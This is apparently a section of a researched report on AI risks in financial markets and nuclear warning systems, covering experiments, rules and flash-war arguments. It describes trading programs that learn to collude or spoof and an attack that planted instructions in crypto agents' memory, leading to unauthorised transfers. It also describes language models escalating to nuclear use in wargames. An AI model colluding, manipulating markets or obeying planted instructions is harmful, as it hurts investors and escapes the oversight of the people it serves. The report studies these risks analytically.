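*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models in a more realistic market, where they submitted buy and sell orders. Each market had either 20 copies of one model or 24 traders split equally between two models. The models tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it, as human investors do. They also expected recent price changes to continue, and acted on their forecasts more consistently than people do. Bubbles were smaller when instructions discouraged these habits and larger when instructions encouraged them.

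In an earlier, more reassuring experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models relied more on the asset's true value than people did and did not reproduce the large bubbles that human traders form. Differences in models and market rules probably explain the disagreement, since Saxena and colleagues also found several models that never formed bubbles.

The experiments show that testing a model alone, or with copies of itself, can be misleading about how it will behave in a mixed market. They do not give the probability of a real crash. Saxena and colleagues' traders only made forecasts, and Ouyang and Sui's could not borrow money or sell shares they did not own, so neither market could produce forced sales like those in cryptocurrencies in October 2025.

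### Learned collusion and manipulation

Programs that use reinforcement learning may also find ways to profit at other investors' expense. Such a program tries different actions, records how much each one earns, and increasingly chooses those that have earned the most.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, placed such programs in a simulated market where a few speculators know more than everyone else about what a share is worth. Yang (2025), in a commentary with the same title, describes this market as a repeated version of a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle. In Kyle's model, the price responds to the total of all orders, so informed traders who buy too much reveal what they know and drive up the price they pay.

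Two such traders gain by holding back. Suppose, to simplify, that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and that the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy.

| What the two traders do | Shares each buys | Profit of each | Rise in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 3,333 | $11,111 | $6.67 |
| Hold back together | 2,500 | $12,500 | $5.00 |
| One holds back, the other buys more | 2,500 and 3,750 | $9,375 and $14,063 | $6.25 |

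Both traders earn more when they both limit their buying, but either could earn even more by buying more while the other holds back. Their restraint also leaves the price further from the share's true value, which makes the price less useful to other investors.

Dou and colleagues found that the programs sustained these higher profits in two ways. When there was little random trading and many other investors ignored information about the share's value, the programs learned to punish one another. If an unusual price suggested that one of them had traded too much, the others traded aggressively for a while. Random trading makes this harder because it hides what caused the price to move.

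Under other conditions, the cause was a bias in how the programs learned. A large trade is riskier than a small one, so bad luck can make it look unprofitable after a few attempts. The program then stops making large trades, even though they would have been profitable, and gets no new results to correct its estimate. Good luck does not create the same lasting error, because the program keeps making the trade and later results correct the estimate. If every program has this bias, they all avoid large trades without monitoring one another.

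The columnist Brown (2025) objected in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires an agreement, which Dou and colleagues say the programs did not have. His objection to the word is reasonable, but other investors get worse prices with or without an agreement, and the lack of one may make the behaviour harder to punish.

It is less clear how often this would happen in a real market. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two firms setting prices for goods. The firms' programs could learn to collude within 50,000 rounds, but they learned punishments strong enough to make undercutting unprofitable in only 36 per cent of simulations. A review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), noted that some earlier results disappeared when researchers added random noise. Real markets are noisy, which weakens the case for learned punishment more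 than the case for a shared learning bias.

If trading algorithms learned to collude, they would raise trading costs rather than cause a sudden crash. This would not trigger price bands or market-wide halts, because prices could stay slightly wrong indefinitely without moving far enough.

Learned manipulation could have quicker effects. AFM describes how a program with a goal of selling might learn that it can raise the price by placing buy orders first. Nobody would have programmed it to spoof the market, whereas Sarao used a program built for that purpose. The FMSB considers such behaviour conceptually possible. It also describes a program that misclassifies the effect of its own trades as a signal and trades faster in response, much as the fund company's program did in 2010.

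Outsiders could also manipulate an agent directly. The AFM cites research in which attackers planted instructions in the stored memory of cryptocurrency-trading agents. The agents later made unauthorised transfers as if these were part of their original task.

### Faster runs on banks and funds

Banks have always been vulnerable to many customers withdrawing at once. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 million and has $10 million in cash and $95 million in loans, which it can sell quickly only at 80 cents on the dollar. If depositors withdraw $30 million, the bank has to sell $25 million of loans to raise the other $20 million. It then has $70 million of loans and owes $70 million. If it must sell more loans at that price, it can no longer repay everyone. A depositor who expects others to withdraw more than $30 million therefore has good reason to withdraw first, even if the loans are sound.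 Funds that allow daily withdrawals but hold bonds that are slow to sell face a similar problem.

An AI agent managing a household's savings could move them within seconds of a worrying report about its bank. People take longer because they have to hear the news, log in and choose another bank. If many households used the same agent, it might also move all their money in response to the same signal.

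This danger is still mostly hypothetical. According to Breeden, consumers have used agents mainly for recommendations, while people still carry out the transactions. Deposit insurance also gives insured customers, and any agent acting sensibly for them, less reason to join a bank run. But stock-market circuit breakers would not help in a run, because halting trading in a bank's shares does not stop customers from withdrawing money.

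### Trades that supervisors cannot explain

Knight's staff could not find the fault in its router in time, even though the router followed rules that programmers could read. With a model that has learned its rules, there may be no faulty line of code. AFM notes that such a model can change its behaviour as its data change, even if the code stays the same. Comparing the new software with the old, a natural first step after a failure, might then reveal nothing.

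The FMSB recommends that firms pay less attention to a model's internal reasoning and more to its output. A firm can check whether a price forecast was accurate without knowing how the model produced it, and can block an oversized order whatever caused it. This advice is sensible for limiting losses, but a supervisor who wants to know whether a program manipulated the market, or whether it is safe to restart, needs some explanation of why it traded.

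In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), Tobias Adrian, an economist who has led the International Monetary Fund's work on capital markets, said supervisors did not need to understand every technical detail, only enough to judge a firm's controls and resilience. He acknowledged that even this might be difficult when programs make decisions for themselves.

### How AI could make markets safer

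AI might also supply liquidity when people would not. According to AFM, market makers with better forecasts are less likely to lose money to better-informed traders, so they can offer better prices and keep trading in volatile periods. A model that could quickly tell a faulty price from a justified one might have kept some firms trading in 2010.

The weakness in this argument, as the same study points out, is that markets under stress do not behave as they did in the historical data on which the models were trained. A model may therefore be most reliable on ordinary days, when liquidity is already plentiful. Whether firms would let it keep trading on a day like 6 May 2010 also depends on how much they are willing to lose.

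There is better evidence for using AI to catch errors. The AFM reports that some securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds, already use AI to flag trades that may fail to settle. Adrian expects it to help firms detect fraud and analyse complex trading books. At Knight, a monitoring program that recognised the unread emails as a warning could have alerted staff before the market opened.

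Existing price bands and halts would also apply to AI trades, since they work regardless of what moved the price. The FMSB makes a similar argument about firms' internal limits, which normally sit between the AI and the market. It accepts that this protection would weaken if firms also put AI in charge of those limits.

### Official assessments and new rules

In 2026, Breeden put cyber attacks ahead of trading as the Bank of England's most urgent AI concern, and the Bank's July report on financial stability also warned about high share prices in the AI sector, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). The July report also found that borrowing in equity markets had increased significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). Such borrowing would add forced selling to any fall in share prices,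 including one that AI trading started.

Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed and said it was running simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June it joined the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, in an experiment with language models as portfolio managers, announced in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The central banks plan to compare the models with rule-following programs, find out what makes the models act alike and test ways to prevent it.

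International bodies have so far concentrated on guidance. In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The practices cover the duties of boards and managers and each stage of a model's development and use. Good management at each institution would reduce individual errors, but it cannot show whether 20 institutions would sell at the same time.

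Officials and industry disagree about whether trading rules need to change. The FMSB currently sees no clear need for separate AI rules, since existing rules on trading algorithms apply to AI. The AFM wants firms to test how their models behave when others react in the same way, and to record each time they retrain a model or change its goal. It also suggests making a named person or company responsible for each trading agent. These are proposals, and trading firms in 2026 still work mainly under rules written for earlier algorithms.

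Britain's Financial Conduct Authority planned to consult in 2026 on making markets more resilient to outages, according to CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives*. Wholesale firms reported 170 operational incidents to the regulator in 2025, and outside suppliers were the root cause of 26 per cent. These incidents, which did not necessarily involve AI, show that firms already depend on suppliers whose failures they cannot control. Firms that relied on a widely used AI model would depend on its supplier in the same way.

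### Which market safeguards AI would weaken

The safeguards differ in how much they depend on conditions that AI could change.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Order and position limits inside a firm | A limit that can block orders without help from the trading model | Little for one firm, but many firms could sell together while each stays within its limit |
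| Kill switch | Someone who notices in time, and a fault that lies in one firm | Less time to notice, and faults that several firms share |
| Price bands for single shares | A sudden move in the share's price | Little, though slow or widely spread selling can already stay inside the bands |
| Market-wide halt | Buyers who return, and linked markets that also stop | Buyers may reach the same conclusion as sellers, or trading may move elsewhere |
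| Cancelling mistaken trades | Prices far from the reference price | Little for obvious errors, but small distortions from learned collusion would not qualify |

Automatic limits and price bands don't depend on a person reacting in time, so they still work when trading gets faster. A manual kill switch is more vulnerable because it does. In 2022 a Citigroup trader cancelled most of a mistaken sale, but a faster program would have sold more before the trader could react. Breeden said that relying on a human to check every action by an AI agent was unlikely to be realistic, so automatic limits are the safer way to stop a single firm's error.

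But limits on single firms do not prevent a large combined sale. If 50 firms may each sell $100 million of shares and their models all issue sell orders, together they can sell $5 billion without breaking any limit. That is more than the $4.1 billion the fund company sold in 2010.

Switching off one firm would not stop such a sale either. Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide control that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. It would have to be selective, because some of the same models might be supplying most of the bids. Switching them all off could leave human sellers with almost no buyers.

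A market-wide halt avoids that problem by stopping everyone, but it works only if enough buyers return. *Agentic Trading* (2026) identifies the main benefit of a halt as giving information time to spread. That should help when programs are reacting mainly to one another's trades, as they were in 2010. It would help much less if many models had processed the same data and estimated that shares were overpriced, since they could produce the same estimate again during the halt. In Saxena and colleagues' experiment, the models that had the asset's true value still followed the trend while doing so was more profitable. The experimental market had no halts, so the results don't show whether a halt would have changed how those models traded.

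The largest gap is in markets that have no comparable safeguards. Adrian warned that AI could bring fast, automated trading to assets that people now trade slowly, often privately instead of on an exchange. Circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective there. The FMSB describes a hypothetical case where two firms use learning programs to quote prices for the bonds of medium-sized companies. If both programs stopped quoting in response to the same signal, a halt in the share market would not bring back a buyer for the bonds. A fund that needed cash might then have to sell its shares as soon as the halt ended.

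## AI in nuclear warning and command, and the people meant to check it

Exchanges can halt trading while firms look for a fault, but nobody can pause a missile attack to check whether the warning is real. Nuclear warning has relied instead on people who doubted what their screens showed. Governments that are adding AI to their armed forces promise to keep people in control, but those people may stop doubting the system once it is nearly always right.

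### Sensors, advice and launch orders

The risks depend on what the AI does. In sensor analysis, a program is meant to distinguish a rocket plume from sunlight on a cloud, which Oko's computer failed to do in 1983. In decision support, a program gathers reports, predicts what an enemy will do or suggests options to a commander. A program with launch authority could, on its own, order missiles to be fired.

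There is no public evidence that the United States, Russia or China has given AI launch authority. AI's role in sensor analysis and decision support is harder to assess, because governments keep most details of their warning systems secret and most of what is known concerns conventional war. The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data to find targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in an Army corps used it to match the work of a targeting team of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used it to get information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days.

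Kahn and colleagues list nuclear command and control among the areas where armed forces are introducing algorithms, but they describe in detail only systems for conventional warfare. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but that the military must never let it make the decisions.

Russia's best-known automated launch system is still Perimeter, a Soviet-era backup that can transmit a launch order after the leadership is lost. As far as is known, it follows fixed conditions and does not use AI. According to the Pentagon's annual reports, China has been building satellites and radars that could let it launch on warning. Little is publicly known about the software that analyses their data.

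AI could also influence a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear system, even if it were kept away from the launch equipment. In the earlier example using Bayes' rule, a screen showing a mass attack had an 8 per cent chance of being right in a calm year and a 99 per cent chance in a severe crisis. If an AI intelligence tool wrongly persuaded leaders that an enemy was preparing to strike, they would use the crisis figure and mistake a false alarm for an almost certain attack.

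### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, a US defence law made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Both commitments concern the last steps before a launch, and neither bans the use of AI in warning or intelligence.

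The Biden administration had already made a broader promise in its 2022 nuclear review, to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as those that carry it out. Britain and France made a similar promise that year. Warning clearly informs the decision, so a human has to take part in it, but an officer who only forwards the machine's conclusion would arguably satisfy the wording.

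At the United Nations, most countries wanted a broader rule. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over those systems until all nuclear weapons are gone. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those voting against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

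The nuclear powers voted this way because they were unwilling to let the General Assembly set the terms. Several of them had already promised not to let machines launch missiles, so the votes do not mean that they want this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation's fear that a separate resolution on military AI would lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

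Verification is the bigger weakness. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't easily tell whether an officer in another country's command post questions the software or just accepts its answer. A 2023 political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, comes closer to addressing this problem. Under the declaration, governments should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. It is voluntary too, and other diplomacy on military AI has been slow. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, reports that the third summit in a series on responsible military AI was postponed.

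### Russia's satellites and its 2024 doctrine

Russia's ability to detect missile launches from space appears to have worsened just as its published grounds for using nuclear weapons have widened. Between 2015 and 2022 it launched six Tundra satellites to replace Oko, and the new system needs at least four. In December 2025 Podvig concluded from orbital observations that only one still worked, according to NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025). He soon qualified this in a post listed in his *Blog archive*, dated 1 January 2026 and titled "Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet". Orbital data can show whether a satellite still corrects its course, but not directly whether its sensor works.

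If most of the satellites have failed, Russia cannot watch the American missile fields continuously and depends much more on its radars. Satellites helped to correct the radar during the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, but today Russian officers might have no satellite picture for much of the day. Better software could extract more from the radar data, but it could not replace the missing satellites, because the data would still have the same faults.

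Since 2020, Russia's doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data on a ballistic missile attack. In November 2024 the government added reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which covers aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. Podvig reads both versions as permitting a launch based only on warning data. He also thinks the wording may be intended to keep an attacker uncertain.

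The wider wording makes the warning task harder. A ballistic missile has a bright plume and a predictable path, but cruise missiles and drones can fly low, change course and look like other air traffic. Machine learning is a natural choice for sorting thousands of such tracks. Podvig describes a warning system that labels an alarm by its size, for example as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". A program that chose the last label would have no launch authority, but leaders would see from its output that one of their published conditions for nuclear use had apparently been met.

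### Why a person in the loop may not be a check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can make people act on a false alarm, or do nothing about a real danger because no alarm has sounded. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine is difficult. Designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask those people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, and they lose skills they no longer practise. If the computer was installed because it handles more data or works faster than a person, the supervisor cannot repeat its work in time and can only judge whether the answer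 seems plausible.

Petrov had helped debug the computer he was supervising, so he was unusually well placed to make that judgment. His successors may supervise a program that has worked well for years and whose reasoning even its designers cannot fully explain.

People with little time and little reason to doubt an automated system can fail to catch its errors, as happened twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from enemy. Each accident began with an error in the automated aid, and the units normally left the system on its automated settings. In the Tornado case, the British inquiry found that the crew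 had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

More distrust of machines would not have solved every such problem. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Officers need some way to tell when the machine is wrong, such as the direct sensor data that showed the NORAD alarms were false.

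### Testing automation bias with pictures of aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn measured how readily people defer to AI by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones. After most answers, they received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the teammate as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

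They did so 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers in about 20 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A moderate background seems to create more trust than either very little knowledge or a lot, although the differences are modest. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Some of the advice was correct, so these figures measure how often people deferred to it, not how often they were wrong.

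In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to find out whether soldiers behave differently. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

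This is encouraging, but wrong advice still misled the cadets about one time in twelve. It is also unclear how much of the difference between cadets and the public comes from military training. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public only 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, so many members of the public had good reason to prefer the advice to their own answer. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they do not claim to have proved its cause.

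The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, 8.5 per cent of the time against 4.6. How the adviser was described had no connection with whether its advice was right, though Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' confidence as well placed. In a real command post, an officer who trusts a system because of its test record will be misled if the tests missed a fault, as Knight's reviews of its risk controls did.

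Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but that figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The 702 members of the public completed 3,510 easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 1,580 of the easier rounds included it. The published percentages are based on 1,592 rounds. They therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, leaving nothing to change. The same problem would make the rates for following wrong advice too low, because someone who already had the wrong answer could not switch to it.

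Participants in the experiments always gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a warning officer usually sees the machine's conclusion first. The experiments also did not examine whether people notice a danger the machine has missed.

### Fewer false alarms, more mistakes

A more accurate warning system can let more false alarms through to leaders if it makes the officers who check it less careful. Suppose an old system produces 100 false alarms a year and officers catch 99 per cent of them, so one reaches leaders. If a new system produces only ten but officers catch fewer than 90 per cent of them, more than one will reach leaders.

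| | Old system | New system, officers just as careful | New system, officers more trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Share that officers catch | 99% | 99% | 80% |
| False alarms that get through | 1 a year | 1 every ten years | 2 a year |

The new system is worse once officers miss more than 10 per cent of its false alarms. In general, a system with a tenth as many false alarms is worse if officers miss more than ten times the share they missed before. If they already missed more than 10 per cent, the new system could not be worse, because they cannot miss more than 100 per cent. The danger is therefore greatest where officers have been very good at catching false alarms, as they apparently were at NORAD.

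The drop from 99 to 80 per cent is only an illustration, and no experiment has measured such a fall among real warning officers. But a fall is plausible, because a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Officers would also get less practice. An officer who works one shift in five would see about 20 false alarms a year from the old system and two from the new one. Those two would probably be harder to recognise as false, because a good program removes the easy cases and leaves the ones that most resemble an attack. Even an officer as alert as before might then catch a smaller share of them.

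Commanders could use simulated alarms to restore some of the practice, but the false alarm of November 1979 began when simulated data reached live displays. The exercises would therefore have to run on separate equipment.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they act as leaders or advisers. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and vary greatly when the scenario changes. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

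In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

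At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, though models sometimes became less aggressive. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice the game's random accidents turned GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear actions into all-out war.

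GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost every such game against another model. When there was a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of games. Payne suggests that training had taught the model restraint, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override it. He could not confirm this without access to the training.

These games are weak evidence about what would happen in a real command system, mainly because of their rules. On each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The rules for resolving each turn counted territory and damage to military forces but not civilian deaths. Under these rules, using a nuclear weapon to gain ground often worked.

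The set-up also encouraged boldness. The game gave one leader an unpredictable character and a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that the players' opportunity might not come again. No people played the same game, so the results cannot show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that newer models may behave differently.

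Each model also played a whole government by itself, with no officer to question the data and no defence minister to persuade. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A more realistic danger is that a model gives bad advice to a tired or frightened leader, and a game between two models cannot measure how often the leader would accept it.

The games suggest that a model's restraint in one setting may not carry over to another. GPT-5.2 would have seemed safe if tested only without deadlines, but every missile warning comes with a deadline. Payne's games were all in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* examines whether cultural associations in other languages can strengthen restraint. If they can, a model's advice might depend partly on the language an official uses.

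### How AI could improve warning

The strongest argument for AI in warning is that several past false alarms happened because systems were poor at distinguishing missiles from harmless objects and reflections. A well-trained program might have recognised sunlight on clouds in September 1983, or the falling rocket body officially blamed for the radar alarm of October 1979. Fixed-rule programs can exclude only the confusing signals their designers thought of, while a learning program can also find patterns in years of recorded false alarms.

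AI could also combine data from far more sensors than officers can watch at once, including some not built for missile warning. Each additional sensor that detects nothing is evidence against an attack. A separate program could monitor the warning system for faults like NORAD's in June 1980, though a simple fixed rule would have caught that one.

Faster analysis could give leaders more time. In Blair's timetable, warning teams have about three minutes after the first detection to give their assessment, and the president has about seven minutes to decide. If software cut the three minutes to one and every other step stayed the same, the president would have about nine. That benefit would disappear if planners used the faster analysis to set an earlier launch deadline.

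The main technical problem is a shortage of examples. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so a program would have to learn to recognize one from test launches and simulations. Its training data would cover false alarms far better than real attacks. In November 1979, a simulated attack reached NORAD's screens and caused a false alarm. A program trained on similar simulations might have rated that attack as almost certainly real.

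### Which old safeguards AI would change

Past alarms ended because officers doubted them, compared sensors or passed the question to another command post, and because leaders had time to wait. AI's effect on these safeguards would depend on how it was used.

| Safeguard | AI that analyses sensor data | AI that advises commanders |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Weaker if the program is nearly always right and officers lose practice | Weaker if it gives one confident answer, stronger if it sets out the evidence against an attack |
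| Independent sensors | Stronger if each sensor has its own program, weaker if one program handles them all | Weaker if commanders see only a combined conclusion |
| Layers of command | Little change if each level can still see the original data | Weaker if every level reads the same summary |
| Willingness to wait | Stronger if faster analysis leaves more time | Weaker if the advice stresses what will be lost by waiting |

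AI with launch authority would remove most of these safeguards at once. No officer could question the alarm in time to stop a launch, no other command post would have to agree, and the system would wait only if its designers had programmed it to. According to Podvig, Soviet designers required an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Engineers can try to calculate that probability for a series of locks and codes, but they have no accepted way to do so for a learned model facing an attack unlike anything in its training data.

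If AI has no launch authority, the greatest danger is that safeguards that used to be separate come to depend on the same AI, much as a shared model could make market makers withdraw together. If three command posts each have a 1 in 10 chance of believing a false alarm, the chance that all three believe it is 1 in 1,000 when they judge independently, but it could be as high as 1 in 10 when they all rely on the same AI summary.

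A satellite and a radar work on different physical principles, but if one AI model interprets both, an error in the model can make them appear to agree. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command's officers could recognise NORAD's error partly because some sensors also reported to them directly. A warning centre that uses AI could keep a similar arrangement by showing officers each sensor's readings on a display the model cannot alter, and by asking for their own assessment before they see the model's.

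A government's willingness to wait depends less on software than on whether its weapons can survive an attack. If it expects to lose its missiles on the ground, it has a reason to act on the model's first output, no matter how many officers are there to check it.

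## What these cases can and cannot show about catastrophic harm from AI

The false missile warnings and the Flash Crash are standard examples in writing about catastrophic risk from AI. Most writers use them to argue that machines could start a disaster faster than people could stop it, even if the machines were not very intelligent. The argument is partly sound, but several popular versions exaggerate how close these cases came to disaster.

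### From flash crash to "flash war"

A flash war is a conflict that automated systems start or widen faster than people can intervene. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) used the term when governments were about to debate autonomous weapons in Geneva, and drew on both the 1983 alarm and the Flash Crash.

The article's simplest example was a biology textbook that two booksellers offered on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program always set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. At that rate, a $100 book would cost more than $23 million after 52 rounds, and the textbook did reach $23.6 million. Each program followed its rule correctly, but the two rules together produced an absurd price.

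Two countries could get into a similar loop if their cyber defences automatically struck back at an intruder's network. People who noticed might still hesitate to switch off their side's system, because the country that stopped first would be exposed to the other's attacks.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, did much to spread the idea. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, he argued that a whole fleet of autonomous weapons could make the same mistake at once, whereas soldiers make different ones. His 2018 book *Army of None* opens with Petrov's alarm and the claim that "the world almost ended", according to a review by AI and Faith. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he wrote that regulators had managed flash crashes with circuit breakers but that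 battlefields had nothing similar. He repeated the point years later on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying there was no good way to call a timeout in a war.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests safeguards for military AI modelled on the circuit breakers that halt trading in single shares. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, based on an existing one for incidents at sea, so that governments could share information about the systems they deploy. Either might help as long as both sides wanted to avoid a war. But an exchange can halt all trading because it runs the market, and nobody has similar power over two opposing armies.

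The comparison with markets also fits some kinds of war better than others. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a country gains little by responding within a second. Cyber attacks and short-range weapons leave much less time, which gives commanders a stronger reason to automate the response.

A flash war might not need autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three US officers, imagined a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China in which neither side had used fully autonomous weapons. In their scenario, human leaders authorised the exchange, and the trouble came from AI that supported decisions.

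Surveys of AI risk have since used these examples. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, used Petrov and the Flash Crash to warn against automated retaliation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) described a similar hypothetical incident "with missiles instead of stocks". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cited the crash as a precedent for losing control of AI without any sudden jump in its abilities, but noted that the crash killed no one.

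### The argument in four steps

These writers differ in emphasis, but most rely on some version of the same argument:

1. Simple automated systems came near to causing severe harm.
2. They could do so because people had connected them to powerful machinery, such as missile forces and stock markets.
3. People are now connecting AI to similar machinery.
4. So AI could cause severe harm without being more capable than people.

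These cases show only that catastrophic harm from AI is possible. They don't show how likely it is, or whether AI more capable than people would be even more dangerous.

### How near the old systems came

The market cases only weakly support the first step. In 2010 most prices recovered within minutes, and Knight's losses were largely confined to that firm. The nuclear alarms may also have been a long way from causing a launch. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that Soviet protocol required a counterstrike, and that one would probably have followed if Petrov had passed on the warning. That claim is much too strong under Podvig's reconstruction, in which the alarm reached Moscow anyway and leaders still had several steps to take before a launch. Defense One wrote that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, but he telephoned them to report a false alarm.

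A defender of the term "near-catastrophe" can reply that it requires only a known path from a fault to severe harm. In 1983 that path included a preliminary command and a second error, and in 2010 it included a market fall long enough to force indebted investors to sell. These paths support a conclusion about what is possible, but they don't show that the world escaped nuclear war by luck in 1983 or that an AI catastrophe is likely.

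Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that a market can recover from a flash crash, whereas the harm from a flash war could be catastrophic. They are right that a war would be worse, but in these cases it would have been harder to start than a crash, because people had to approve a launch but not a trade.

### Whether the danger lies in the connection

If a country is ready to launch on warning, a false alarm is dangerous whether it comes from a computer, a badly worded telephone call or a falling rocket body. A sceptic could therefore say that the nuclear cases are about missiles rather than software and have little to do with AI.

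The first half of that objection is largely right, and the argument depends on it. If the connection creates most of the danger, a program does not have to be clever to be dangerous. People can then also reduce the danger without improving the software, for example by relying on weapons that can survive an attack or by putting a hard limit on a trading firm's positions.

The software still matters because it affects how often errors occur, how far they spread and whether they all happen at once. Better software could also reduce the danger. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that language models can consider the stakes and reason about why only five missiles might appear. This is a serious weakness in the analogy. Petrov doubted the alarm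 because the system was new and the attack was implausibly small. A language model can produce reasons of that kind, which Oko's computer could not. We cannot tell from the alarms of 1979 to 1983 whether a model would give those reasons proper weight under a deadline.

### How far people have connected AI to similar machinery

The third step is truer of some fields than others. As far as is publicly known, people in trading and nuclear command have kept some distance between AI and the most dangerous actions.

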